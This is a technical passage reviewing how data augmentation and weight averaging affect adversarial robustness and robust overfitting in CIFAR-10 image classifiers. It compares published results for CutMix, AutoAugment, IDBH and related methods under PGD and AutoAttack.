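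Gowal and colleagues had tested several of these changes separately, always with only crops and flips. Switching to TRADES added 1.11 points, larger batches added 0.88, and Swish added 0.60. Adding these gains to their baseline of 50.80% gives 53.4%, close to the 53.66% that the 2021 recipe reached without averaging. So these changes seem to explain why the baseline improved. They don't explain the gain from CutMix, since the pad-and-crop network had them too, but CutMix might need one or more of them to work.

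Some evidence suggests that the benefit of CutMix also depends on other training details. Addepalli and colleagues got poor results when they first trained a ResNet-18 with CutMix. They did much better with a different code base and 200 epochs of training, and attributed the improvement to two details of the code. Replacing Swish with ReLU lowered robust accuracy from 49.2% to 46.6%. Applying the penalty on large weights to the batch-normalisation layers as well lowered it to 36.4%. They didn't report the same changes with pad-and-crop, so we can't be sure that CutMix is more sensitive to them. But the drop from ReLU is four times what Gowal and colleagues had measured without CutMix, on a larger network. A team that tried CutMix in 2020 with the usual settings could easily have found no benefit, and averaging alone might not have changed that.

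Training length may matter too. The DeepMind team gave Addepalli and colleagues a result for CutMix on a WRN-34-10 trained for 110 epochs. The network reached 57.6% accuracy against 40-step PGD, only 0.7 points more than TRADES without CutMix, whereas the gain after 400 epochs was almost three points. The two comparisons use different attacks, and the baseline for the short run may differ in other ways. Still, the small gain fits the idea that a network needs longer to learn from more varied images. But the 2021 recipe's 400 epochs came to only about 39,000 weight updates, half as many as in the 2020 runs, because its batches were four times as large.

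For RandAugment, the settings seem to have mattered more than averaging. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used the default settings and lost 3.4 points. The preprint used averaging, but RandAugment still lowered robust accuracy. In the final paper, Rebuffi and colleagues switched to a version of the code in which a low strength actually produces mild changes, tried 12 combinations of RandAugment's two settings, and gained one point. AutoAugment also went from a loss in the preprint to a gain in the final paper, even though its policy comes ready-made, possibly because the final paper combined it with pad-and-crop.

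### Weak blends and large patches

The best strength depended on the kind of augmentation. For MixUp, Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell as α increased, and the best value was 0.2, which blends images only weakly. For Cutout and for CutMix with a fixed patch size, they found that a patch 20 pixels on each side worked best, which covers 39% of the image if it fits inside.

Rice and colleagues preferred α = 1.4 for MixUp and a 14-pixel patch for Cutout. Rebuffi and colleagues' larger network could explain their larger patch, but not their weaker blending, because a network with more capacity should tolerate stronger blending. The weaker blending probably comes from how the settings were chosen. Rice and colleagues seem to have chosen by the error at the end of training, which favours strong augmentation, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues used early stopping and picked the setting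 with the highest peak accuracy. Their curves for unaveraged networks show overfitting when α is close to zero and too little learning when it is large.

The best patch length is less certain. In the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues found that 18 pixels worked best for Cutout, but the best length for CutMix changed when they averaged the weights. Their standard version of CutMix needs no fixed length because it draws the patch's share of the image uniformly at random.

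The ranking of augmentations also seems specific to adversarial training. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) studied ResNet-18s trained in the ordinary way. All had zero robust accuracy, so Olivier and Raj compared them by how many randomly chosen input values an attacker had to control for an attack to work, with the other values fixed at random changes. The attacker needed about 57 values without augmentation, 71 with MixUp and 105 with RICAP, but only 51 with CutMix, the best method in adversarial training. For networks with adversarial training, the attacker needed more than 200.

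### Does augmentation have to preserve low-level features?

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp does worse than the patch methods because it destroys low-level features, such as edges and textures. MixUp blends two photographs, so the edges of one lie over those of the other throughout the image. With CutMix, a small region away from the patch's border still looks like part of a real photograph, however large the patch is. They therefore hypothesise that augmentations "designed for robustness need to preserve low-level features".

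To test this, they trained a WRN-28-10 with each RandAugment operation alone, at strengths 3 and 5, and compared its robust accuracy on the 1,024 held-out images with the median for all 15 operations. The table shows eight of the operations.

| Operation | What it does | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Turns the image into a negative | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | Reduces the number of brightness levels | −0.59 | −4.20 |
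| Solarize | Inverts only the bright pixels | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Rotate | Turns the image | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| Colour | Changes the colour saturation | +0.39 | +0.68 |
| Equalize | Evens out the spread of brightness | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| Brightness | Changes the overall brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 |
| Contrast | Changes the contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |

They concluded that Invert, Posterize and Solarize harm robustness. The evidence is strong for Invert, which did badly at both strengths, and fairly strong for Posterize at the higher strength. It is weak for Solarize, which got 22 fewer images right than the median at one strength and 5 more at the other. The test used only 1,024 images, so the choice of images alone could shift an accuracy of this size by about 1.6 points, or somewhat less when comparing two networks on the same images.

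Removing these three operations and repeating the search raised RandAugment's robust accuracy on the test set from 55.46% to 56.51%. This is better evidence that some of them were harmful, because it was measured on 10,000 images with AA+MT. Adding the reduced RandAugment to CutMix gave 58.09%, the paper's best result for a WRN-28-10 trained without extra images. But that is only 0.59 points more than CutMix alone, and it is the best of 12 settings, so the improvement could be partly luck.

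These experiments only partly support the hypothesis. Posterize fits it well, since it removes fine shading and creates false edges. Invert keeps every edge in place and changes only which side is brighter, so whether it destroys low-level features depends on how those features are defined. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour also alter pixel values throughout the image, yet they did no harm and may have helped. A simpler interpretation is that augmentation hurts when it produces images unlike any in the test set, which contains many dark and pale photographs but no colour-inverted ones.

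The preprint also offers diversity as an explanation for the success of CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 augmented images of each kind and used a measure of visual similarity to find the closest match for each among the training images, the test images and the other augmented images. The closest match was a training image for 96% of MixUp images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images. CutMix images therefore differ most from the training images. But the results for MixUp and Cutout are almost equal, so this measure can't explain why Cutout gave more robust networks than MixUp.

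Addepalli and colleagues challenged the hypothesis. They agreed that changes to colour and contrast are a problem in adversarial training, because an attack works on pixel values. It may perturb two images of the same object quite differently if their colours differ, which widens the gap between training and test images. In their trials, AutoAugment used alone lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 50.0% to 48.1%, as measured with GAMA, a strong attack whose results are usually within about 0.3 points of AutoAttack's.

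Their remedy trains on three versions of each image, one with pad-and-crop and two with AutoAugment, and attacks each of them. The two kinds of image share most of the network but have separate batch-normalisation layers, and a penalty discourages different predictions for versions of the same image. At test time, the network uses the batch-normalisation layers for pad-and-crop. With averaged weights, this method reached 51.7% robust and 86.0% clean accuracy, compared with 50.0% and 82.4% for pad-and-crop alone. Augmentation that changes low-level features can thus help, contrary to a strict reading of the hypothesis.

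Most of that robust gain remained when Addepalli and colleagues replaced the two AutoAugment versions with two more random crops, which gave 51.1% robust accuracy. AutoAugment therefore contributed about 0.6 points of robust accuracy and 2.4 points of clean accuracy. In a variant with three AutoAugment versions, robust accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.6% when both kinds of image shared the same layers instead of having separate ones. This suggests that changing low-level features does harm an ordinary network, which has only one set of these layers.

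## Why does averaging make augmentation useful?

Following Hwang and colleagues, Rebuffi and colleagues explain their result by comparing the averaged network to an ensemble. They argue that averaging the weights of successive snapshots from one training run has much the same effect as averaging the snapshots' predictions. An ensemble gains most when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. CutMix produces such snapshots because it keeps robust accuracy level late in training, when it would otherwise fall.

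When 500,000 images from outside the training set were added, robust overfitting disappeared, but averaging the weights still raised robust accuracy. Averaging therefore had to do more than slow the decline in robust accuracy that overfitting causes. This led Rebuffi and colleagues to hypothesise that averaging helps more when robust accuracy holds steady from one snapshot of the model to the next. They used augmentation to test this without extra data.

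### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

Suppose the snapshots have weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with shares *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on in the average θ̄. The shares add up to 1. Close to θ̄, the output of snapshot *i* on an image *x* is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_i) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + J(\theta_i-\bar\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top}H(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

where *J* contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights and *H* its curvature. In the weighted sum over all snapshots, the terms with *J* cancel, because deviations from an average always add up to zero:

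$$\sum_i a_i f(x;\theta_i) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top}H(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

The left side is the ensemble's prediction, and the first term on the right is the averaged network's prediction. If the output is linear in the weights, *H* is zero and the two are identical. Otherwise they differ by an error that grows with the square of the distance between snapshots. Halving that distance roughly halves the differences between the snapshots' predictions but cuts the error to a quarter.

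An ensemble has a particular advantage under attack. Let *m*ᵢ(δ) be the score that snapshot *i* gives the correct class minus the score it gives some wrong class, when the attacker adds the perturbation δ. The attacker wants to push this margin below zero but has to use the same perturbation against every member:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i a_i\,m_i(\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_i a_i\,\min_{\delta}m_i(\delta)$$

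The ensemble's worst margin is therefore at least as good as the average of its members' worst margins, and it is better unless the same perturbation is worst for every member. If two members with equal shares have worst margins of −1 and +2, the ensemble's is at least +0.5, so the attack fails against the ensemble even though it succeeds against one member.

### Equally good but different

To check that ensembles help, Rebuffi and colleagues trained pairs of WRN-28-10s independently, stopped each network early, and averaged each pair's predictions. The pair trained with pad-and-crop reached 55.69% robust accuracy, and the CutMix pair reached 56.35%. The reported gains over a single network were 1.25 points for pad-and-crop and 3.82 for CutMix. They concluded from these gains that CutMix makes separate runs more diverse.

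The two gains are not quite comparable. The single pad-and-crop network's 54.44% was measured with averaged weights, whereas the single CutMix network evidently had no averaging. If the pad-and-crop pair also had no averaging, its gain over an unaveraged network (53.66%) was 2.0 points. If the pair did use averaged weights, each network was already a kind of ensemble, so there was less to gain from combining them. CutMix probably does produce more diverse runs, but the difference is smaller or less certain than the reported gains suggest.

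Comparing the pairs with the averaged networks supports the ensemble account better. The pair beat a single network with averaged weights under pad-and-crop (55.69% to 54.44%) but lost to it under CutMix (56.35% to 57.50%). Early stopping selects both members of a pair near their best epoch, so overfitting hardly affects them. An average over one pad-and-crop run has only a few good snapshots to use, whereas a CutMix run produces more than a hundred epochs of them after the learning rate drops.

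To measure diversity within a single training run, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots of a network trained with CutMix and no weight averaging. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 test images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack.

This number alone doesn't give the gain from combining the snapshots. Let *u* be the average number of images that only one snapshot gets wrong, and *d* the average number that only one gets right. A majority vote corrects the *u* errors but loses the *d* successes, so it makes *u* − *d* fewer errors than the average snapshot. Rebuffi and colleagues give 888 for *u* but don't report *d*. If *d* were 500, a vote would gain 3.9 points, and if it were 800, less than one point. They also give no count for pad-and-crop, so the experiment shows that CutMix snapshots differ,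 but not that they differ more than pad-and-crop snapshots. Some of the disagreement may come from images so close to the decision boundary that tiny changes in the weights change the prediction.

### How long an average can usefully be

Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the decay rate τ. Longer averages always gave better robust accuracy with CutMix, but with pad-and-crop the best value was τ = 0.9925, which reaches back only 1.4 epochs, and longer averages gave lower robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues got their best result with crops and flips at τ = 0.9975, which also reaches back about one epoch because their batches were smaller.

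The paper's explanation is that longer averages include too many overfitted snapshots. This is probably only part of the reason, because early stopping can pick a moment before overfitting has gone far. But three epochs after the learning rate drops, weights from before the drop still make up 75% of an average with τ = 0.999, compared with 11% for τ = 0.9925. With pad-and-crop, a long average therefore contains either many weights from before the drop or many overfitted ones. CutMix avoids this problem because its weights stay good for the rest of training.

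Later papers also report that degraded snapshots spoil the average. *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang, 2022) describes how averaging the weights of past networks gets worse late in training. *MEAT* (2024) attributes the problem to abnormal weight values in the overfitted snapshots, and takes the median of past weights instead of the mean. If one weight has the values 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90 in three snapshots, the mean is 0.64 but the median is 0.52. The method reduced robust overfitting and had the best robustness under AutoAttack in its comparison. This result is hard to explain purely as ensembling, because a median of weights doesn't correspond to averaging predictions even when the network is linear in its weights, so where the weights lie seems to matter too.

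### Linear in the image or in the weights?

The ensemble argument works only if the network's output is linear in the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues say it is commonly known that adversarially trained networks are "locally linear" and cite three papers. Two of them, on the MultiTargeted attack and on a training method called local linearization, concern small changes to the image rather than to the weights. In the third, Chen and colleagues argue that averaging makes the loss flatter around the weights. This means that the loss changes little when the weights change, not that the output changes in proportion to them.

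A network can be linear in the image without being linear in its weights. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, both equal to *w*, outputs *w*²*x*. For any fixed *w*, this is exactly linear in *x*. But averaging the predictions for *w* = 1 and *w* = 3 gives 5*x*, while the averaged weight, 2, gives 4*x*. Deep networks multiply weights across dozens of layers, so there is no general reason to expect their outputs to be linear over large changes in the weights.

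The two properties may still occur together in practice. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that, of the methods compared, its linearization method also gave a PreAct ResNet-18 the flattest loss around its weights. However, this result again concerns flatness, and it covers only one method.

Better evidence comes from the training curves of Rebuffi and colleagues. The averaged network's robust accuracy dips briefly just after the learning rate drops. An ensemble of predictions should hardly get worse when better members join it, so the approximation seems to fail at that point. Later, the learning rate is ten times lower and the weights move less, so the approximation should be much better. The missing premise is therefore plausible where it matters most to the argument, but the cited papers don't establish it. One could test it directly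 by averaging the predictions of the snapshots from one run and comparing the result with the network that has their averaged weights, but Rebuffi and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Where averaging helped most

If averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady, it should help most with augmentations that prevent the late decline. For Cutout and MixUp, the gains below are the largest at any augmentation strength in the preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues. The other gains come from the final paper, although the unaveraged CutMix figure is inferred from the pair experiment.

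| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging | Gain | Late decline without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 | Not reported |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 | Yes |
| Cutout | – | – | Up to 2.05 | Yes |
| CutMix | About 52.5% | 57.50% | About 5.0 | No |
| MixUp | – | – | Up to 5.79 | No |

Four of the five rows fit the hypothesis. The exception is the network trained without augmentation, which has the largest gain even though its robust overfitting should be the worst. Rebuffi and colleagues give its two accuracies only as a reference in a figure caption and don't discuss what they mean for the hypothesis.

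The benefit of averaging depends on more than how poorly a network does without it. The network without augmentation has by far the lowest unaveraged accuracy, and MixUp has a lower peak than the patch methods. If averaging simply helped the worst networks most, that could explain why a weaker network catches up. It would not explain why CutMix overtakes pad-and-crop with averaging, or why the network without augmentation never catches up.

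Averaging therefore seems to have two benefits. It can smooth out a noisy checkpoint, which probably explains most of the gain without augmentation. It can also combine many good snapshots into a network better than any of them, as seems to happen with CutMix. The claim that averaging helps most when overfitting is reduced holds for the second benefit but not for averaging in general. The ensemble argument requires a long stretch of training in which the snapshots are equally good but different from each other, and preventing overfitting is one way to get it. A network without augmentation might have such a stretch before the learning rate drops, but the paper doesn't include the training curve that would show whether it does.

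### Do both methods flatten the loss?

A rival explanation is that averaging and augmentation both lead to weights around which the loss is flatter. Chen and colleagues argued that averaging does this. Yoo and Yoon (2025) gave the most general argument that augmentation does too, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*.

Their proof translates changes in the weights into changes in the image. A small shift of the weights alters the network's output on an image, and some small change to the image would alter the output in the same way. If training has already made the network give the right answer for all image changes of that size, the shift in the weights does no harm either. An augmentation that covers every image within a distance *r*ₓ of the original then guarantees a flat region of radius

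$$r_\theta = \frac{\sigma^{x}_{\min}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}}\; r_x$$

around the weights. Here σˣ_min measures how strongly the output responds to the image in the least sensitive direction, and σᶿ_max how strongly it responds to the weights in the most sensitive one. Yoo and Yoon measured 0.20 and 52.56 on CIFAR-100. With those values, covering a radius of 1 around each image guarantees a radius of only 0.004 around the weights.

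The proof assumes that the output is approximately linear in the weights. Yoo and Yoon justify this assumption with the theory of very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The rival account therefore relies on the same doubtful assumption as the ensemble argument.

The theorem also fits adversarial training poorly. It doesn't cover augmentations that change the label, such as MixUp and CutMix. It requires an augmentation to fill a whole ball around each image, but Cutout only blanks out patches, which leaves almost all of that ball empty. Adversarial training also already guards against every small change within ε, so by the theorem's logic, the attack should do most of the flattening and leave little for augmentation to add.

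Yoo and Yoon trained their networks without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix (a relative of AugMix) gave flatter solutions than plain training on all three of their measures. Errors under an ℓ2 attack fell by 1 to 12 points. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, however, the error rose slightly with all five augmentations they tested, from 98.5% to between 99.5% and 100%. Nearly every ℓ∞ attack succeeded with or without augmentation, so these figures are weak evidence of how flatness relates to ℓ∞ robustness.

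### Measured flatness in adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness in adversarially trained networks directly. They shifted the weights of a ResNet-18 in random directions by up to half the norm of each layer, attacked the test images afresh, and recorded how much the loss rose on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

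A smaller rise means a flatter loss. Across all the networks tested, the correlation between this measure and the loss under attack was 0.85. The loss also became less flat as soon as the baseline began to overfit. The table shows robust errors under AutoAttack, with flatness measured at the end of training.

| Training | Robust test error, final | Robust test error, early-stopped | Robust training error, final | Rise in loss |
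|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 62.8% | 54.6% | 10.7% | 1.21 |
| With averaged weights (τ = 0.9975) | 60.0% | 53.0% | 10.0% | 1.28 |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.9% | 0.49 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 53.6% | 43.1% | 0.35 |

Augmentation clearly made the loss flatter, but averaging did not. Stutz and colleagues list averaging among the methods that improve flatness, yet none of the four values of τ they tried made the loss flatter than the baseline on this measure.

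This doesn't refute the idea that averaging can flatten the loss, because their longest average reaches back about one epoch and so contains only overfitted weights by the end of training. Comparing the early-stopped networks or using a longer average would be a fairer test. The drop in early-stopped error from 54.6% to 53.0% isn't conclusive by itself either. They tested on 1,000 images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points, and two of the shorter averages did worse than the baseline. But the drop agrees with the gain that Gowal and colleagues found on the full test set.

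### Telling the two accounts apart

The clearest evidence for ensembling comes from the pairs of independent networks. Averaging the predictions of two CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points. This did not change the weights, so a flatter loss around them cannot be the reason for the gain. Combining different networks is enough to produce a gain of the size we need to explain.

The pattern of gains also counts against flatness as the whole explanation. Compared with an unaveraged pad-and-crop network, CutMix alone lost about 1.1 points, averaging alone gained 0.8, and the two together gained 3.8. If each helped by making the loss flatter, CutMix should have helped on its own, and averaging should have added less with CutMix than without it. The ensemble account predicts this pattern, because CutMix creates useful members and only averaging combines them.

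Flatness may still explain why the ensemble works. When the network's output curves little as the weights change, the approximation error is small, so the averaged network can approximate an ensemble of more varied snapshots. Augmentation would then help by keeping training in a region where averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions. Measuring flatness for CutMix with and without averaging at the same epoch would help test this. Stutz and colleagues did not test CutMix or combine any augmentation with averaging.

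### What this means for the causes of robust overfitting

Averaging with pad-and-crop alone delayed the late decline but didn't prevent it, which fitted the small-loss explanation but left the sharp-landscape one open. In trials by Stutz and colleagues, robust error rose between the early-stopped network and the final one by 7.0 points with averaging and 8.2 points without it. But the averaged network was no flatter, so the comparison didn't test the effect of flatness and doesn't settle the matter.

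The training losses also fit the small-loss explanation. At the end of training, the average loss on attacked training images was 0.17 for the baseline, 0.15 with averaging, 1.08 with AutoAugment and Cutout, and 0.99 with adversarial weight perturbation. Only the two networks with a high loss avoided most of the decline. They were also the two flattest, so we can't tell from these four networks whether the high loss or the flatness matters.

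Flatness alone evidently doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing nearly halved the rise in loss under random weight shifts, from 1.21 to 0.65, yet the final robust error was still 61.2%. Giving random labels to 30% of the images in each batch worked much better, with a final error of 56.2%, although on average it sets nearly the same targets as label smoothing. It worked better because a network can fit a constant soft label but not one that keeps changing. The network failed on only 8% of attacked training images with smoothing, compared with 30% with random labels.

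That result also fits the memorisation explanation, since the network cannot memorise labels that change from batch to batch. So do the results on the WRN-28-10, where CutMix and MixUp, which mix labels, stopped the late decline but Cutout did not. But mixed labels can't be essential, because AutoAugment with Cutout keeps the original labels and still prevented nearly all of the decline on a ResNet-18. When Carmon and colleagues tried AutoAugment without Cutout on the larger WRN-28-10, it did nothing to stop overfitting. Perhaps an augmentation has to be strong enough, for the size of the network, to keep the network from fitting the training images closely, and mixing labels is just an effective way to do that.

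The explanation based on shared features has the least evidence for or against it. It may explain why CutMix and MixUp work, but it doesn't obviously explain why AutoAugment with Cutout does. Computing the similarity score of Wei and colleagues for networks trained with each of these augmentations could settle part of the question.

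## Can augmentation help without weight averaging?

Augmentation can beat early stopping without weight averaging if its strength suits the network. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, raised the robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 48.2% to 50.7% under AutoAttack by changing only the augmentation. An earlier reported gain of this kind, from AutoAugment, largely disappeared when they tested it with the same attack.

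### The dispute over AutoAugment

In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Tack, Yu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with plain PGD training and tested the final network with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 44.9% with crops and flips, 50.0% with Cutout and 55.2% with AutoAugment. Their version of AutoAugment included crops, flips and a 16×16 Cutout patch. The best checkpoint with crops and flips reached 52.7%, so AutoAugment seemed to beat early stopping by 2.5 points.

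Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with the same settings and saw the same improvement under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the final AutoAugment network beat the early-stopped baseline by only half a point (48.71% against 48.21%). They also tried a WRN-34-1, a very narrow network with about half a million weights. AutoAugment again did better under PGD late in training, but under AutoAttack its final network was almost two points worse than the early-stopped baseline (43.3% against 45.1%). The AutoAugment checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy did even worse under AutoAttack, at 42.6%.

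They don't explain why PGD overrates these networks, but the loss it maximises is a likely reason. If *z*ₖ is the network's score for class *k*, *p*ₖ the probability it gives that class, and *y* the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,(\nabla_\delta z_k-\nabla_\delta z_y)$$

PGD therefore pushes towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4 and one wrong class has 0.58, nearly all the push goes towards that wrong class. If three wrong classes have 0.2 each, the push splits three ways, even though the attack only needs one of them to overtake the correct class. Augmentation that makes a network less confident can spread the probabilities in this way. AutoAttack also uses a loss based on score differences, which singles out the strongest wrong class.

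One variant that Tack and colleagues tried had an average confidence of only 0.37 on clean images, while their other networks were above 0.56. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of ordinary TRADES training under PGD (53.6% versus 50.8%) but lower under AutoAttack (43.3% versus 46.3%). They too suspected that very low confidence was the cause.

Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, found the same problem with CutMix on a WRN-34-10. Of the seven augmentation methods they compared, CutMix had the highest accuracy under PGD (60.1%) but only the fifth highest under AutoAttack (53.3%). They attribute the gap to gradients that mislead the attacker. However, CW, which also follows gradients but uses a loss based on score differences, lowered accuracy to 56.9%, so PGD's choice of loss explains at least part of the gap.

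AutoAugment did help on the same WRN-34-10, raising robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.3% to 54.6%. Gowal and colleagues had found that it slightly reduced robust accuracy on a WRN-28-10. Li and Spratling suspect that some teams used "AutoAugment" to mean only the colour and shape operations, without Cutout.

### Matching predictions under attack

The main proposal of Tack and colleagues was a penalty to use alongside AutoAugment. At each training step, they make two augmented versions of an image, *x*₁ and *x*₂, attack each separately, and penalise the network if its two predictions differ:

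$$\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f(x_1+\delta_1)\,\|\,\hat f(x_2+\delta_2)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The hat means that the predictions are sharpened before the comparison by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. The penalty is added to the average adversarial loss on the two versions.

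The idea is that the direction of a successful attack carries information about the image. In 77% of the successful attacks examined, the network chose the wrong class it had rated most likely on the clean image. If an attack on one augmented version of a cat image makes the network see a dog, an attack on another version should do the same. Matching predictions on the unattacked versions raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 55.2% to 53.1%.

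Under AutoAttack, the method clearly reduces robust overfitting, but its advantage over early stopping is often small.

| Dataset, network and loss | Crops and flips: best → last | AutoAugment and penalty: best → last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, plain | 47.63% → 40.43% | 49.05% → 48.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.32% → 46.32% | 49.01% → 47.68% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, plain | 51.24% → 45.62% | 54.08% → 52.36% |
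| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.02% → 46.17% | 53.11% → 51.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, plain | 25.38% → 19.85% | 25.52% → 24.55% |

The penalty itself may add nothing here. It gained 1.2 points over AutoAugment under PGD, but under AutoAttack, Li and Spratling measured 48.71% for AutoAugment without the penalty, slightly higher than the 48.57% in the first row. Consistency training beats adversarial weight perturbation by a point under PGD but trails it by a point under AutoAttack.

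### How hard should an augmentation be?

Li and Spratling looked for the properties that make an augmentation useful in adversarial training. The first is hardness, which they define with the help of a network *M* that has had adversarial training without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of }M\text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of }M\text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

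Hardness allows very different augmentations to be compared. Their *M* had a robust accuracy of 46.9% on the original images and about 30% when the images were either rotated by 15° or had an 11×11 patch blanked out, so both augmentations have a hardness of about 1.56 (46.9/30).

They set twelve operations to levels of hardness between 1.04 and 3.12 and trained WRN-34-1 networks with each, augmenting half of the images. To keep diversity constant, they fixed the position of the Cutout patch for the whole of training. As hardness rose, the gap between the best and last checkpoints generally shrank, while accuracy went through three phases:

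1. Clean and robust accuracy both rise. Only a few operations showed this phase, at low hardness, when the network still has the capacity to fit the altered images.
2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising. The network can no longer fit all the images well, but it overfits less.
3. Both fall, because the network now learns too little, and this costs more than the reduction in overfitting gains.

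The third phase appeared in experiments that combined operations, moving from crops and flips to Cutout and then to AutoAugment and TrivialAugment, which applies a random operation at a random strength. This phase explains how an augmentation can stop robust overfitting and still give a worse network than early stopping.

They acknowledge that the measure has flaws. At one level of hardness, shifting the image or removing most of its colour worked no better than no augmentation. Near-grey images may be harder to classify under attack but less varied to learn from. The trials of single operations also relied on PGD, which had overstated AutoAugment's benefit, so some of the robustness gains may be too large. The trials of combinations used AutoAttack.

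### Three kinds of diversity

The second property is diversity, which Li and Spratling varied in three ways while trying to hold hardness constant.

| Kind | What they varied | Effect of more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Number of operations to choose from, up to ten | Less overfitting and higher clean and robust accuracy, especially with harder operations |
| Spatial | Fixed or random position of the patch or crop | Much less overfitting and higher clean and robust accuracy at almost every hardness |
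| Strength | Range of strengths around the same average | Higher clean accuracy for almost all operations, but higher robust accuracy only for Cutout, cropping and rotation |

The spatial experiment is the most convincing because it changes only whether the patch moves. The patch hides the same amount of the image in both conditions, but a fixed patch lets the network memorise the rest of the image, while a moving one changes which part is visible from epoch to epoch. This fits the memorisation account of robust overfitting and shows that augmentation can work without softening labels.

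They advise making augmentation as diverse as possible but only moderately hard. Earlier studies of ordinary training recommended increasing both diversity and hardness, which may be why augmentation methods tuned for ordinary training are often too hard for adversarial training.

### Cropshift and IDBH

Pad-and-crop has limited diversity because it only shifts the image. If it cuts three columns from the left, a black strip three columns wide always appears on the right. Cropshift, which Li and Spratling designed to replace it, chooses what to cut and where to put the remainder separately:

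1. Choose the total number of rows and columns to remove, for example 8.
2. Divide this number at random, for example into 5 columns and 3 rows, which leaves a region of 27×29 pixels.
3. Choose at random which part of the image this region comes from.
4. Place it at a random position on a black 32×32 background.

This example alone allows hundreds of versions, whereas pad-and-crop allows 81 in total. The number of removed lines also controls hardness directly. With pad-and-crop, a 4-pixel border may remove four rows and four columns or nothing.

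Cropshift is one layer of the full scheme, IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"). The scheme may first mirror an image, then apply Cropshift, then one colour or shape operation, and finally Random Erasing, a variant of Cutout with patches of varying size and shape. Each layer has its own probability and range of strengths. A search over 80 combinations, each needing a full run of adversarial training, took about 412 hours on one A100 processor.

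The table shows their AutoAttack results for the PreAct ResNet-18 without weight averaging, each the mean of three runs. The strong version of IDBH always erases a patch, and the weak version does so half the time.

| Augmentation | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 48.09% |
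| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.68% | 48.83% | 48.62% |
| IDBH, weak | 84.98% | 50.34% | 48.94% |
| IDBH, strong | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

Strong IDBH beats the early-stopped baseline in robust accuracy by 2.5 points at its best checkpoint and by 1.8 at its last. Accuracy on clean images also rises. Replacing Cropshift with a retuned pad-and-crop lowered the best robust accuracy from 50.74% to 50.15%, so most of the gain comes from the scheme as a whole rather than from Cropshift alone.

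Cutout also beats the baseline by a point here, unlike in the 2020 trials. Li and Spratling used a 20-pixel patch, whereas Rice and colleagues had settled on 14 pixels. The baseline's standard deviation of 0.57 points makes this gain less certain than the one from IDBH.

On a WRN-34-10, strong IDBH raised the best checkpoint from 53.4% to 55.8%, even though its settings came from the smaller network. On SVHN the gain was from 47.5% to 54.6%, but the baseline there used no augmentation.

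### Why the best hardness depends on the network

The best IDBH settings found by search differed between networks. The ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, did best when Cropshift removed up to ten lines and Random Erasing followed. The WRN-34-1 did best when Cropshift removed at most five lines, with no erasing. The best Cutout patch was 20×20 pixels for the ResNet-18 and 8×8 for the WRN-34-1.

Li and Spratling explain this by treating adversarial training as ordinary training with an added penalty on how fast the loss changes as the image changes. The penalty uses some of the network's capacity, and harder images need more of what remains. A small network therefore reaches the third phase, where both accuracies fall, at a lower hardness.

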